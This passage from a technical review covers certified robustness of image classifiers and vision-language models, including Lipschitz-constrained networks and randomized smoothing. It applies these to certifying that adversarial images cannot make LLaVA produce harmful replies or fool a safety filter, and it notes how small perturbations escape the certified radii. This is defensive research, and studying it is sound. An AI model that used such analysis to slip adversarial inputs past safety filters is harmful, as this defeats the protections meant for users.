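If u(x) has length 10, the example gives a radius of 1/L_u, assuming that L_u exists. In a transformer encoder, L_u has to cover all the attention layers, and a product of 10⁶⁴ would give a radius of about 10⁻⁶⁴. Delattre and Cao list the lack of useful Lipschitz bounds for transformers as an open problem in certification.

### Through a generative model

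In a generative VLM, the image encoder's output still passes through a projector and a language model. The projector adds little difficulty, since in LLaVA it is the linear layer mentioned earlier, whose Lipschitz constant is its spectral norm.

The language model receives the projected image tokens and the prompt tokens. It consists largely of attention layers, and its sequences can be far longer than an image encoder's. Delattre and Cao consider the known bounds vacuous for sequences of thousands of tokens. Castin and colleagues' bound applies to unmasked attention, in which each token attends to all the others, whereas language models usually mask later tokens.

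These are problems of size, because the output up to this point is continuous. For a fixed prompt and a fixed beginning of the reply, small changes to the pixels only slightly change the scores that the language model assigns to every possible next token. Let L be a Lipschitz constant for this list of scores with respect to the pixels, valid for any beginning of the reply. L would cover only changes to the image. Delattre and Cao point out that no common measure exists for continuous changes to an image and discrete changes to a text.

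The model's output stops being continuous when it chooses a token. If the model always takes the highest-scoring token, an arbitrarily small change can reverse a near-tie and lead to a completely different reply. CLEVER also fails on these jumps. No Lipschitz constant can bound them, so a finite L for the scores doesn't give a finite constant for the judge's probability.

One can still certify that the whole reply stays the same. Let m_t be the lead of the chosen token at position t, given the original reply up to that point. If the perturbation is smaller than m_t/(√2·L) at every position, the first token can't change, so neither can the second, and so on to the end. The smallest lead therefore determines the radius. This guarantee is much stricter than safety requires because it covers the exact wording. In a reply of 100 tokens, a single near-tie between two synonyms with a lead of 0.02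 limits the radius to about 0.014/L, even though swapping them would be harmless.

Many systems draw each token at random according to its probability instead of always taking the most likely one. With this sampling, the judge's average score over all possible replies is a continuous function of the pixels. Changing the next-token scores by a vector of length d changes the probability of any set of next tokens by at most d/(2√2). These changes add up over the reply, so for replies of at most T tokens, the average judge score has a Lipschitz constant of at most T·L/(2√2).

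For T = 100 this is about 35L, so an average non-toxic probability of 0.9 would give a radius of 0.4/(35L), or about 0.011/L. Within that radius the average stays above 0.5, but individual replies may still be harmful. The constant also depends on the sampling temperature, the number the scores are divided by before softmax. These figures assume a temperature of 1. At 0.1 the constant is ten times larger, and it grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero, where the model always picks the top token.

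## Networks built to have a small Lipschitz constant

If every layer of a network preserved the length of every vector, the product of the layer norms would be 1 at any depth, and the certified radius would be the margin divided by √2. Ordinary training doesn't produce such layers, so designers have to build the constraint in.

### Constraining one layer

Spectral normalization divides a layer's weight matrix by its norm, which makes the layer's Lipschitz constant 1. If a layer doubles its first input and halves its second, its norm is 2, so the normalized layer preserves the first input and shrinks the second to a quarter. After ten such layers, the second input would be about a million times smaller, and the network could hardly use it.

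Orthogonal layers avoid this loss. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, so it only rotates or reflects vectors. *Lipschitz Thinking* describes Parseval Networks, a 2017 design that adds a penalty on the size of WᵀW − I to the training loss. The penalty competes with the classification loss, so the weights end up only close to orthogonal.

Other designs calculate W from a matrix θ that the optimizer can change freely. The Cayley transform sets A = θ − θᵀ and

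W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹,

which is orthogonal for every θ. If θ has rows (0.3, 0.7) and (0.2, −1.1), then A has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), and W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), a rotation by about 53 degrees. Luo and colleagues point out that the formula can't produce orthogonal matrices with an eigenvalue of −1, such as reflections. For convolutional layers, one applies it after a Fourier transform, which turns the convolution into a small matrix multiplication at each frequency. The complex arithmetic makes training more expensive.

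Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, change the optimizer instead. An ordinary training step adds a matrix to W, which leaves it no longer orthogonal. Their optimizer multiplies W by a small rotation, the exponential of a matrix A with Aᵀ = −A. To save time, they usually replace the exponential with the first terms of its series, such as I + A + A²/2, which is not quite a rotation. In two dimensions, approximating a rotation of 0.03 radians this way lengthens vectors by about one part in ten million, so 10,000 steps would lengthen them by 0.1%. They therefore replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training data.

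LipNeXt also uses no ordinary convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that, if pixels leaving one edge re-enter at the opposite edge, a convolution on a single channel preserves length only if it shifts the image, possibly reversing its sign. Their network therefore passes information between neighbouring positions by shifting a quarter of its channels by one step, with a sixteenth of all channels moving in each of four directions. Without the shifts, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

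### Activations and the training loss

ReLU also has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its slope is zero for negative inputs, so the gradient can shrink at every layer. If each of ten layers kept half of the gradient's squared length, the gradient at the input would be 32 times shorter than the bound allows. The MinMax activation avoids this because it only reorders its inputs, putting the larger of each pair first. LipNeXt takes the absolute value of three quarters of its channels and leaves the rest unchanged, so every slope is 1 or −1.

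In a network made only of orthogonal layers and activations that preserve the gradient's length, the gradient of the margin has length √2 wherever it exists, as the certificate assumes. The certified radius can still be smaller than the true distance to the decision boundary, because the direction in which the margin falls fastest may change along the attacker's path.

A known Lipschitz constant is of little use without a large margin. *Lipschitz Thinking* compares two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network had a margin of only 0.34, which corresponds to a certified radius of about 0.24.

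The training loss therefore has to reward margin directly. A simple choice is the hinge loss,

max(0, √2·ε − margin),

which is zero once the correct class leads by enough to certify the radius ε. For ε = 1 the required lead is 1.41. GloRo, a method from 2021, gets a similar effect by adding an artificial class whose score is the runner-up's plus √2 times ε and the network's Lipschitz constant. If the predicted class still wins, the radius is certified. LipNeXt's loss, EMMA, adjusts the required lead to the rival that is actually close, so that training doesn't demand the full radius against every class.

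### Results on ImageNet

Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt with LiResNet (2023) and BRONet (2025). They trained a separate LipNeXt model for each radius. The radius 0.14 is 36/255, rounded.

| Network | Parameters | L2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 0.14 | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 0.14 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet, with generated training images | 86 million | 0.14 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
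| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 0.14 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 1 | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Hu and colleagues report a lead of 3 percentage points at the smaller radius and 8 at the larger. The 3-point lead excludes the BRONet trained with generated images, which comes within 0.5 points of a network about 23 times its size. At radius 1, the only competing network has about one fortieth as many parameters as theirs.

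Both radii are small compared with the L2 change of up to 24.3 that Li and colleagues' attack on VLMs allows.

### How tight the certificates are

The share of images that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation of a given size lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. Hu and colleagues don't report accuracy under attack for ImageNet, so the clean accuracy has to serve as a crude upper bound. For the largest LipNeXt at radius 1, the share is therefore between 22.4% (certified accuracy) and 41.0% (clean accuracy).

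Better evidence exists for smaller images. *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) collects results at a radius of 36/255 under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. CHORD LiResNet is a later version of LiResNet with 49 million parameters, and CPL XL is a residual network with 236 million. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 64-by-64-pixel images.

| Network | Dataset | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Certified | Difference |
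|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHORD LiResNet | CIFAR-10 | 87.0% | 82.3% | 78.1% | 4.2 |
| CHORD LiResNet | CIFAR-100 | 62.1% | 55.5% | 50.1% | 5.4 |
| CHORD LiResNet | Tiny ImageNet | 48.4% | 42.9% | 37.0% | 5.9 |
| CPL XL | CIFAR-10 | 78.5% | 71.3% | 64.4% | 6.9 |

For about 4% to 7% of the images, the attack finds no adversarial example within the tested radius, and the certificate doesn't prove that none exists. This is a large improvement on ordinary networks, where the product of norms gives a radius too small to be useful. But a small gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack at one radius doesn't mean that each image's certified radius is close to its minimum adversarial perturbation. For example, an image with a certified radius of 0.15 counts as certified here even if its nearest adversarial example is at a distance of 2.

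These comparisons also depend on the software calculating the constant correctly. *Lipschitz Thinking* describes work by Tobler and colleagues, who found exploitable errors in GloRo's original code. In one demonstration, the code certified a model on 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, although a larger share of the images had adversarial examples within that distance. Such errors can arise when power iteration stops too early. LipNeXt doesn't need power iteration, but it trains in a 16-bit number format, so its constant depends on how much rounding disturbs the orthogonal matrices.

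### Transformers

Self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant, so a transformer needs different components before its Lipschitz constant can be constrained. *CertViT* (Gupta and Verma, 2023) starts from pre-trained vision transformers and replaces the usual dot products between tokens with a distance-based score. Its algorithm alternates between shrinking each layer's weights and restoring the layer's original outputs, then fine-tunes the whole network. In Menon and colleagues' comparison, its certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 was 33.1% on CIFAR-10 (clean accuracy 75.1%), 9.1% on CIFAR-100 (46.2%) and 2.3% on Tiny ImageNet (36.3%).

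LipShiFT drops attention and shifts channels between positions, much as LipNeXt does. With 49 million parameters and generated training images, it reached 73.6% clean and 65.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. CHORD LiResNet, which is the same size and also used generated images, scored about 13 points higher on both. On Tiny ImageNet, LipShiFT reached 36.2% clean and 28.1% certified accuracy.

When trained without generated images, LipShiFT had Lipschitz constants of 192 on CIFAR-10, 47.7 on CIFAR-100 and 26.7 on Tiny ImageNet. These values alone don't show which model is most robust, because they depend on the scale of the scores.

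LipShiFT's certified accuracies may be too high. Menon and colleagues multiply the Lipschitz constant at inference by 1 minus the dropout rate, to compensate for dropout during training. In PyTorch, which they use, dropout does nothing at inference, so I see no proof that the deployed network's constant is smaller by that factor. At a dropout rate of 0.6, the adjustment makes every certified radius 2.5 times larger. This rate gave the highest certified accuracy in their tests, which they attribute to the adjustment.

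In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) kept attention but divided its scores by the vector dimension d instead of √d. This version has a finite Lipschitz constant as long as its inputs are bounded. They also removed layer normalization and limited the norm of every weight matrix throughout training. Their largest models had 145 million parameters and predicted the next token of internet text.

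| Model | Proven Lipschitz bound | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 39.4% |
| Weight norms up to 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| Weight norms up to 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| Weight norms up to 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |

The last model matched the ordinary one, but it needed four times as much training text, and its bound is useless for certification. The bound grows quickly because weight norms above 1 give the blocks constants above 1, which multiply from block to block. Newhouse and colleagues limit this growth with weighted residual connections. In a network with N blocks, each connection adds (N − 1)/N of its input to 1/N of the block's output, so a block with a constant of 1 doesn't raise the bound. But if each of 12 blocks has a constant of 100, each weighted sum has a constant of 9.25, and the product over all the blocks is about 4 × 10¹¹.

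The true constant may be far smaller than 10²⁶⁴. On one batch of text, the largest activation in that model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary one. Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the model operates far from the worst case, but this measurement can't support a certificate.

*Lipschitz Thinking* states that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipShiFT comes closest, but it has no attention, so whether it counts as a transformer is debatable.

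### Does the constraint itself cost accuracy?

One explanation for the lower accuracy is that constrained networks can represent fewer functions. For example, |x| equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is a two-layer network whose layers each have norm √2. Scaling each norm down to 1 changes the output to |x|/2. *Lipschitz Thinking* cites a 2019 result by Anil and colleagues that norm-constrained ReLU networks can't represent |x| at its full slope, however many layers they have.

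Better components remove much of this limit. Networks that sort their activations can approximate any Lipschitz function with a single output (the proof uses the L-infinity norm), and so can 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU. It is still an open question whether this also holds for functions with several outputs, such as a classifier's scores.

Newhouse and colleagues repeat a more general reply by Béthune and colleagues. If a classifier has Lipschitz constant L, dividing its scores by L makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing its decisions. Limiting the constant to 1 therefore doesn't exclude accurate classifiers, although a particular architecture may be unable to represent them. The difficulty is keeping a useful margin after the division.

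LipNeXt's results support this view. The 2-billion-parameter network has a clean accuracy of 57.0% when trained for a radius of 0.14 and 41.0% when trained for a radius of 1. The architecture and the constraint are the same in both cases, so the constraint can't explain the 16-point difference. LiResNet, a much smaller network, lost 27 points.

Network size and training data also affect certified accuracy. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0% by making the network four times as wide. On CIFAR-10, a larger network alone didn't help at every radius. Increasing the network from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.42 from 45.9% to 43.3%, which they attribute to overfitting. With generated training images and 512 million parameters, clean accuracy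 rose to 92.7% and certified accuracy at the same radius to 55.8%.

On CIFAR-10, much of the loss comes from training and scale. The evidence for this is weaker on ImageNet, where going from 1 to 2 billion parameters added only about one point of certified accuracy at either radius. More data may also help there, but the gains will probably diminish. Prach and Lampert found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

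### What a vision-language model would need

A CLIP-type model would need a new image encoder, for example one built like LipNeXt. The caption encoder could stay as it is, because the captions don't change during certification. With a 1-Lipschitz encoder and an image vector u(x) that is not scaled to length 1, the earlier formula becomes

r = ⟨u(x), t_c − t_j⟩ / ‖t_c − t_j‖₂.

This is the distance from u(x) to the plane where the two captions score equally. Ordinary contrastive training scales the image vector to length 1, so it doesn't reward this distance. To reward it, the training loss would need a margin term for the unscaled vector.

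Components for such an encoder are available, for example in the PyTorch library of orthogonal and 1-Lipschitz layers presented in *Orthogonium* (2026). But none of the networks above is a VLM, and Hu and colleagues leave training LipNeXt on image–text pairs to future work. CertViT's results suggest that converting an existing encoder would work much worse than training a new one.

A generative VLM would also need a constrained language model, and even a Lipschitz bound of 10 would not be enough. Newhouse and colleagues measure changes by the root mean square of a token vector's entries. With 768 entries per token and a vocabulary of 50,000, a bound of 10 in that measure corresponds to an L2 bound of 10 × √(50,000/768), or about 81.

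If the image encoder and projector both have a Lipschitz constant of 1 and the average non-toxic probability is 0.9, the earlier formula gives a certified radius of about 0.00014 for sampled replies of up to 100 tokens. Changing one colour value by a single brightness step is a change 28 times larger than this radius. The language model in this example would also predict the next token correctly only about half as often as an ordinary one.

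## Adding Gaussian noise to obtain a known Lipschitz constant

Randomized smoothing turns a model of any size or architecture into one with a known Lipschitz constant. It runs the model on many copies of the image, each with different Gaussian noise added, and takes the average or majority vote of the outputs. The original network keeps its weights and needs no special layers, but the guarantee applies only to the smoothed model.

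### Deriving the constant

Let f be any function of an image with values between −1 and 1. For a generative VLM, f could be 1 if the judge rates the reply harmless and −1 if it rates the reply harmful. The smoothed function is

F(x) = E[f(x + z)],

where z adds independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation s to every pixel value, and E stands for the average over the noise. Written as an integral, this is

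F(x) = ∫ f(t) · φ_s(t − x) dt,

where φ_s is the probability density of the noise. The image x appears only in the density, so differentiating F leaves f untouched:

∇F(x) = E[z · f(x + z)] / s².

This identity is a form of Stein's lemma. It holds even if f jumps, because the density is smooth.

To bound the gradient, take any direction u of length 1. The slope of F in that direction is E[⟨u, z⟩ · f(x + z)]/s². Since f never exceeds 1 in size, the slope is at most E|⟨u, z⟩|/s². The number ⟨u, z⟩ is a one-dimensional Gaussian variable with standard deviation s, and its average absolute value is s√(2/π). F therefore has the Lipschitz constant

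L = √(2/π)/s ≈ 0.80/s

in the L2 norm. Neither the depth of the network nor the number of pixels appears in it.

If f takes values between 0 and 1, subtracting ½ shifts them to between −½ and ½ without changing the gradient. The Lipschitz constant is then 1/(s√(2π)), or about 0.40/s, which is half the constant for a function with values between −1 and 1. Using the smaller constant for such a function would double the radius and invalidate the proof.

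The jumps between written replies, which made the earlier certificates fail, are not a problem here. With s = 0.5 and an average non-toxic probability of 0.9, the radius is 0.4/0.80 = 0.50, compared with 0.00014 for the constrained language model.

### Cohen's radius

Suppose there are two classes and the model assigns a fraction p of the noisy copies to the same class. With the Lipschitz constant 0.40/s, the certified radius is (p − 0.5) · s√(2π). For p = 0.9, this is 1.00s. The radius cannot exceed 1.25s because p is at most 1.

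In 2019 Cohen and colleagues proved a larger radius,

r = s · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For p = 0.9 the radius is 1.28s.

The improvement is possible because F can have the slope 0.40/s only where p = ½. For a given p, F is steepest when the function being averaged is 1 on one side of a plane and 0 on the other, since this puts all the ones where ⟨u, z⟩ is largest. The slope is then φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/s, where φ is the standard normal density. At p = 0.9 this is only 0.18/s. The derivative of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so the two factors cancel and Φ⁻¹(F(x)) has the Lipschitz constant 1/s everywhere. This transformed score is zero exactly where F = ½, so dividing it by 1/s gives Cohen's radius, which is therefore an ordinary gradient-norm certificate for a rescaled margin.

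| Share p | Radius from the constant 0.40/s | Cohen's radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25s | 0.25s |
| 0.75 | 0.63s | 0.67s |
| 0.9 | 1.00s | 1.28s |
| 0.99 | 1.23s | 2.33s |
| 0.999 | 1.25s | 3.09s |

The difference is small near the decision boundary and large for confident predictions. No method can certify more than Cohen's radius from p and s alone, because a model with a flat decision boundary fails at exactly that distance.

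With more than two classes, most implementations certify only that p stays above ½. This guarantees that the class wins, although a class can also win with a smaller share.

### Finite samples

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it from n noisy copies of the image. The Clopper–Pearson method turns the number of copies classified as the top class into a lower bound on p, which is wrong with probability at most α. Cohen's formula uses this bound in place of p. With α = 0.001, certifying 1,000 images should produce at most about one invalid bound on average.

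If 90% of the copies agree and α is 0.001, the radius is about 1.11s with 1,000 copies and 1.23s with 10,000, compared with 1.28s for a known p. Sampling also limits the radius of a model that never wavers. If all n copies agree, the lower bound is α^(1/n), which gives these maximum radii for α = 0.001:

| Noisy copies | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50s |
| 1,000 | 2.46s |
| 10,000 | 3.20s |
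| 100,000 | 3.81s |

CLEVER has no such confidence level because it estimates a maximum. Smoothing estimates the average of a quantity between 0 and 1, and a region that the noise rarely reaches can't change that average much.

### Using the gradient as well

Smoothing also bounds how fast the gradient changes. Differentiating the noise density twice shows that the second derivative of F in direction u is

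E[f(x + z) · (w² − 1)]/s², where w = ⟨u, z⟩/s.

Here w is a standard normal variable. For f between −1 and 1, the absolute value of the expression is at most E|w² − 1|/s², or about 0.97/s². This bound is a valid gradient-Lipschitz constant K even for a smoothed ReLU network, which has no such constant before smoothing. For f between 0 and 1, K is about 0.48/s².

With p = 0.9 and a gradient of zero at the image, the earlier curvature formula gives a radius of 1.29s, almost the same as Cohen's. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* derives the largest radius certifiable from both p and the gradient norm. If the gradient is as large as p allows, the worst case is again a flat boundary and the radius equals Cohen's. If the gradient is zero, the worst case has a wrong region on each side of the image. By the paper's formula, the radius then rises from Cohen's 1.28s to 1.64s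 for p = 0.9, and from 0.25s to 0.68s for p = 0.6. For p = 0.99 it rises only from 2.33s to 2.58s.

These are upper limits on the gain, and having to estimate the gradient norm reduces it. The certificate needs an upper bound on the norm (the paper's text once mentions a lower bound, but its theorem gives an upper one). Averaging the network's own gradients can't provide this bound, because the samples can all miss a rare, very steep region that contributes much to the true average. The paper instead multiplies each noise vector by the model's output and takes inner products between pairs of the resulting vectors. The number of samples this requires grows in proportion to the number of pixel values. Even on MNIST images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels, significant gains appeared only with 10 million samples.

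A variant called dipole smoothing evaluates the model at x + z and x − z. If both outputs are wrong, the errors lie on opposite sides of the image, and an attacker can't move towards both at once. The number of samples required no longer depends explicitly on the image size. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with s = 0.25, dipole smoothing gave modest gains, particularly with a million samples. It mainly helped images with small radii, and any decreases in large radii were typically less than 1%.

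### From CLIP to generative models

Cohen's radius applies directly to a CLIP-type model with a fixed list of captions. But each new list of captions makes a new classifier, which needs its own certificate. Nirala and colleagues addressed this problem in 2023 with incremental smoothing and caching. The vectors of the noisy images can be reused because they don't depend on the captions.

The main later papers address written replies (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*), the image encoder (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026, *Feature-Space Smoothing*), and attacks that change both image and text (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*).

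| Work | Certified output | Noise s | Samples per input | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seferis and colleagues | Majority verdict on the replies, harmless or harmful | 0.5 | up to 10,000 | LLaVA 1.6, with Gemma 2 (9B) as judge |
| Xia and colleagues | Similarity of image vectors, and the resulting class or caption | 0.125 to 0.5 | 10,000 | CLIP, SigLIP 2, EVA-CLIP |
| Delattre and colleagues | "Unsafe" flag for an image with its text | 0.5 and 1.0 | 10,000 | LLaVA-Guard |

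### A majority verdict on the replies

Noisy copies of an image rarely produce identical replies, so smoothing would be useless if every wording were its own class. Seferis and colleagues therefore add an oracle, a second model that sorts replies into a few classes. In their experiments, the oracle labels each reply harmless or harmful. The prompt stays fixed, the noise affects only the image, and Cohen's formula gives the radius within which the majority label can't change. For a robot that follows written commands, the classes would be its possible actions.

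They also describe a version for open-ended questions, in which the oracle compares each new reply with the earlier ones and groups those with the same meaning. The proof for this version is less complete because their theorem assumes only two kinds of answer, whereas the algorithm creates its classes from the replies it samples. Another run, or a slightly changed image, could produce different classes.

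The oracle can make mistakes, and the theorem corrects for them. If it mislabels a share ε of the replies and labels a share q harmless, then the true harmless share is

p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

For q = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, p is 0.94. When q is above ½ and ε is below ½, p is at least q, so Seferis and colleagues conclude that one can ignore the errors and use q.

This is correct only if the oracle is equally likely to make either kind of error. Suppose it never flags a harmless reply but misses 20% of the harmful ones. If 45% of the replies are harmless, it labels 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 56% of them harmless. Most replies are therefore labeled harmless although most are harmful, even with an error rate of only 11%. Unless we assume symmetric errors, the certificate covers only the oracle's labels.

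The experiments used harmful prompts from earlier work on image attacks, such as a request for instructions on how to rob a bank. With 100 samples, the average certified radius was about 60% of the radius with 1,000 samples and about 50% of the radius with 10,000. The maximum radii in the table have almost the same ratios (1.50/2.46 = 61% and 1.50/3.20 = 47%), as expected if nearly all the replies to most prompts were harmless. Certified accuracy fell less, and with 80 to 100 samples it was about 10% lower than with 1,000 and about 15% lower than with 10,000. Seferis and colleagues describe the average radius with 10,000 samples as similar to that of image classifiers. One of the four prompts they show in detail got no certificate because the model mostly complied with it.

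Four A100 graphics cards could process up to about 50 noisy copies of an image together, so these took only 1.6 seconds. A hundred copies took 2.8 seconds, and 1,000 took about 38 seconds. At the speed measured for 1,000 copies, the million samples that helped dipole smoothing would take more than ten hours per image.

Seferis and colleagues also call the result a lower bound for "the original VLM", which doesn't follow. The original model answers the image without noise, but that single image has zero probability under Gaussian noise, so the reply to it doesn't affect the smoothed verdict. The model could write a harmful reply to that image and harmless replies to all the noisy copies. Its minimum adversarial perturbation would then be zero, while the smoothed verdict would have the largest possible radius. Elsewhere they acknowledge that the smoothed system doesn't produce the same kind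 of output as the VLM.

A deployed system therefore has to use the majority verdict itself, for instance to decide whether to answer. If it then shows the user the reply to one noisy copy, that reply can still be harmful. At p = 0.9, one noisy copy in ten gets a harmful reply.

### Certifying the image encoder

Xia and colleagues smooth the image encoder instead of the whole model. Their smoothed encoder averages the unit-length vectors of many noisy copies of an image. The certificate is a lower bound on the cosine similarity between the smoothed encoder's output for a perturbed image and the original encoder's vector for the clean image.

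The proof turns similarity into a number between 0 and 1. Let S be the average over noisy copies of (1 + c)/2, where c is the cosine similarity between a copy's vector and the clean vector. By the argument behind Cohen's radius, Φ⁻¹(S) changes by at most 1/s per unit of distance. After a perturbation of length ε, the similarity is therefore at least

2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/s) − 1.

The average similarity over noisy copies of the input stays at or above 0.5 within a radius of s(Φ⁻¹(S) − Φ⁻¹(0.75)), where s is the standard deviation of the noise and S is the average similarity at the original input, rescaled from [−1, 1] to [0, 1]. If that average is 0.8, then S = 0.9, and s = 0.5 gives a radius of 0.30.

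Existing encoders do poorly because noise moves their vectors too far. Xia and colleagues therefore add two trained components, a denoiser with about 10 million parameters before the encoder and a small network after it that corrects the vector. The encoder's weights stay fixed. The figures below are for s = 0.5 and 2,500 ImageNet images from 50 classes. The classification results use both components.

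| Encoder | Average similarity radius, encoder alone | With both components | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at 0.5 | At 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.101 | 0.455 | 95.9% | 72.6% | 50.0% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.134 | 0.514 | 97.7% | 81.3% | 64.0% |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.009 | 0.363 | 96.6% | 71.3% | 57.3% |

Ordinary smoothing of the class decision gave similar average radii with the same encoders and components: 0.83 against 0.82 for CLIP, 1.23 against 1.14 for SigLIP 2, and 0.83 against 0.91 for EVA-CLIP.

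The encoder's certified similarity alone can't explain the classification results. By the formula, a class certificate at distance 1.0 requires a similarity radius of at least 0.66. With SigLIP 2, fewer than 20% of the images have a radius that large, yet 64% have a class certificate at distance 1.0. The certificate presumably covers the output of the classification layer, which Xia and colleagues trained for this task and which noise may disturb less. If so, the guarantee doesn't automatically carry over from a shared encoder to every task.

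Retrieving the right caption is harder. If two captions are a distance D apart and the cosine gap between them is g, the choice is safe only if the similarity stays above √(1 − (g/D)²). In the earlier example, where the gap is 0.05 and the captions are 0.5 apart, this threshold is 0.995, so even mild noise would prevent a certificate. On COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, CLIP found a correct caption for 56.1% of the images, and 10.8% had a certificate at distance 0.25 (with s = 0.25). The figures for SigLIP 2 were 67.7% and 20.6%.

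The COCO results at larger distances look too high. SigLIP 2 has certificates for 16.0% of the COCO images at distance 0.5, but on ImageNet with the same noise, no image had a guaranteed similarity of even 0.5 at that distance. Keeping the right caption normally requires a similarity much higher than 0.5. Both results can hold only if some COCO images are far more stable under noise than the ImageNet images.

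Xia and colleagues describe a lower confidence bound for ordinary smoothing but not for their own S, which they estimate from 10,000 samples. Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to averages of bounded quantities, would give a 99.9% lower confidence bound about 0.019 below the estimate. In the example above, S would fall from 0.90 to 0.88 and the radius from 0.30 to 0.25.

They also smoothed the encoders inside LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo, but for these generative models they measured only resistance to attacks. With an L-infinity limit of 16/255, the strongest attack reduced LLaVA's accuracy on a ten-class task from 92.4% to 3.8%. The smoothed version, using only eight noisy copies, kept 87.2% accuracy at that limit and 35.2% at 32/255. Smoothing with eight copies took 0.89 seconds per image, compared with 0.53 for one copy. The defence adds little time and appears effective, but it provides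 no certified radius for the written reply.

### Attacks on image and text together

Delattre and colleagues certify LLaVA-Guard, a safety filter that labels each pair of image and text safe or unsafe. The certificate guarantees that an unsafe pair keeps its label if an attacker changes the image by at most ε in L2 and appends at most d tokens to the prompt.

The method adds Gaussian noise to the image, and a denoiser cleans it before it reaches the filter. Each token in the part of the text the attacker can write has a 25% chance of being replaced by a random one. For each noisy image-text pair, the proof takes the ratio of its probability under the attacked input to its probability under the original. Among filters with a given share p of unsafe verdicts, the worst one flags the pairs with the smallest ratios. For an image alone, those pairs lie on one side of a plane, which gives Cohen's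 result. For an image with text, the ratio is the product of an image part and a text part, so an image and a text that are each only slightly suspicious can together cross the boundary. Separate certificates for the image and the text therefore can't be combined into a joint certificate just by adding them.

The tests used 400 pairs from a collection of hateful memes in which the image and the text are each harmless alone but hateful together. The following averages cover only the 100 pairs for which at least one method could certify something, so they are higher than the averages for all 400 would be. The average image radius was 3.76 with one appended token allowed, compared with 3.99 for a certificate that covers only the image. The average text budget was 3.07 tokens, compared with 3.26 for text alone.

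The radii also depend on an unusual threshold. Instead of a majority, the smoothed filter needs an unsafe share of only τ = 0.000046, and the image radius becomes

r = s(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)).

Since Φ⁻¹(τ) is −3.91, this adds 3.91s to Cohen's radius. An average radius of 3.99 is impossible with s = 0.5 and 10,000 samples, so it must come from the runs with s = 1.0. With a majority threshold, the same formula would give an average of only about 0.08 before setting negative radii to zero.

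A low threshold is legitimate for a filter that should rarely miss anything, but it means that an attacked pair within the certified radius may get an unsafe verdict on as few as one noisy copy in 22,000. At that rate, a deployed filter that checks 10,000 copies would have only about a 37% chance of flagging any of them. A low threshold also makes false alarms more likely, because one flagged copy in 22,000 is enough to block a harmless pair. Delattre and colleagues call the threshold conservative, but also state that smaller values yield larger radii and tolerate weaker confidence.

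With three appended tokens and an image radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 38% for s = 0.5 and 36% for s = 1.0. With five or more tokens, almost no pair had a certificate. If the attacker could change tokens anywhere in the prompt, the average text budget fell to 0.33 tokens, since one or two words often decide whether a pair is hateful. Certification took about 500 seconds per input on an H100, compared with 156 seconds for the image alone.

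An attack that directly targeted the smoothed filter on 20 examples never broke the certificate. Within the certified limits, it raised the smoothed probability of a safe verdict to about 74%, but breaking the certificate would require more than 99.995%. The certificate may be far from tight, or the attack may have been too weak.

### Noise, accuracy and image size

A larger s increases the radius at a given p, but p falls as the noise hides more of the image. In tests by Xia and colleagues, noise with s = 0.25 reduced LLaVA's accuracy from 92.4% to 80.4% on the ten-class task and from 54% to 44% on science questions about images. Encoders trained to resist attacks weren't more robust to noise. With one such encoder, TeCoA, classification accuracy fell from 88.2% to 59.2%. The denoiser and the averaging recovered most of the loss on the ten-class task, where smoothed LLaVA reached 89.8% on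 noisy images.

Noise in the text does more damage. In experiments by Delattre and colleagues, replacing a quarter of the tokens in the prompt reduced the filter's accuracy from 100% to 32%. When only the appended part was noisy, accuracy was 95%.

The noise is also far larger than the perturbations it protects against. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and s = 0.5, the noise on a 224-by-224 colour image has an L2 length of about 194. The largest radius that a majority vote over 10,000 copies can certify is 3.20 × 0.5 = 1.60. An attacker can reach that distance by changing every value by about 0.004, which is about one brightness step out of 255.

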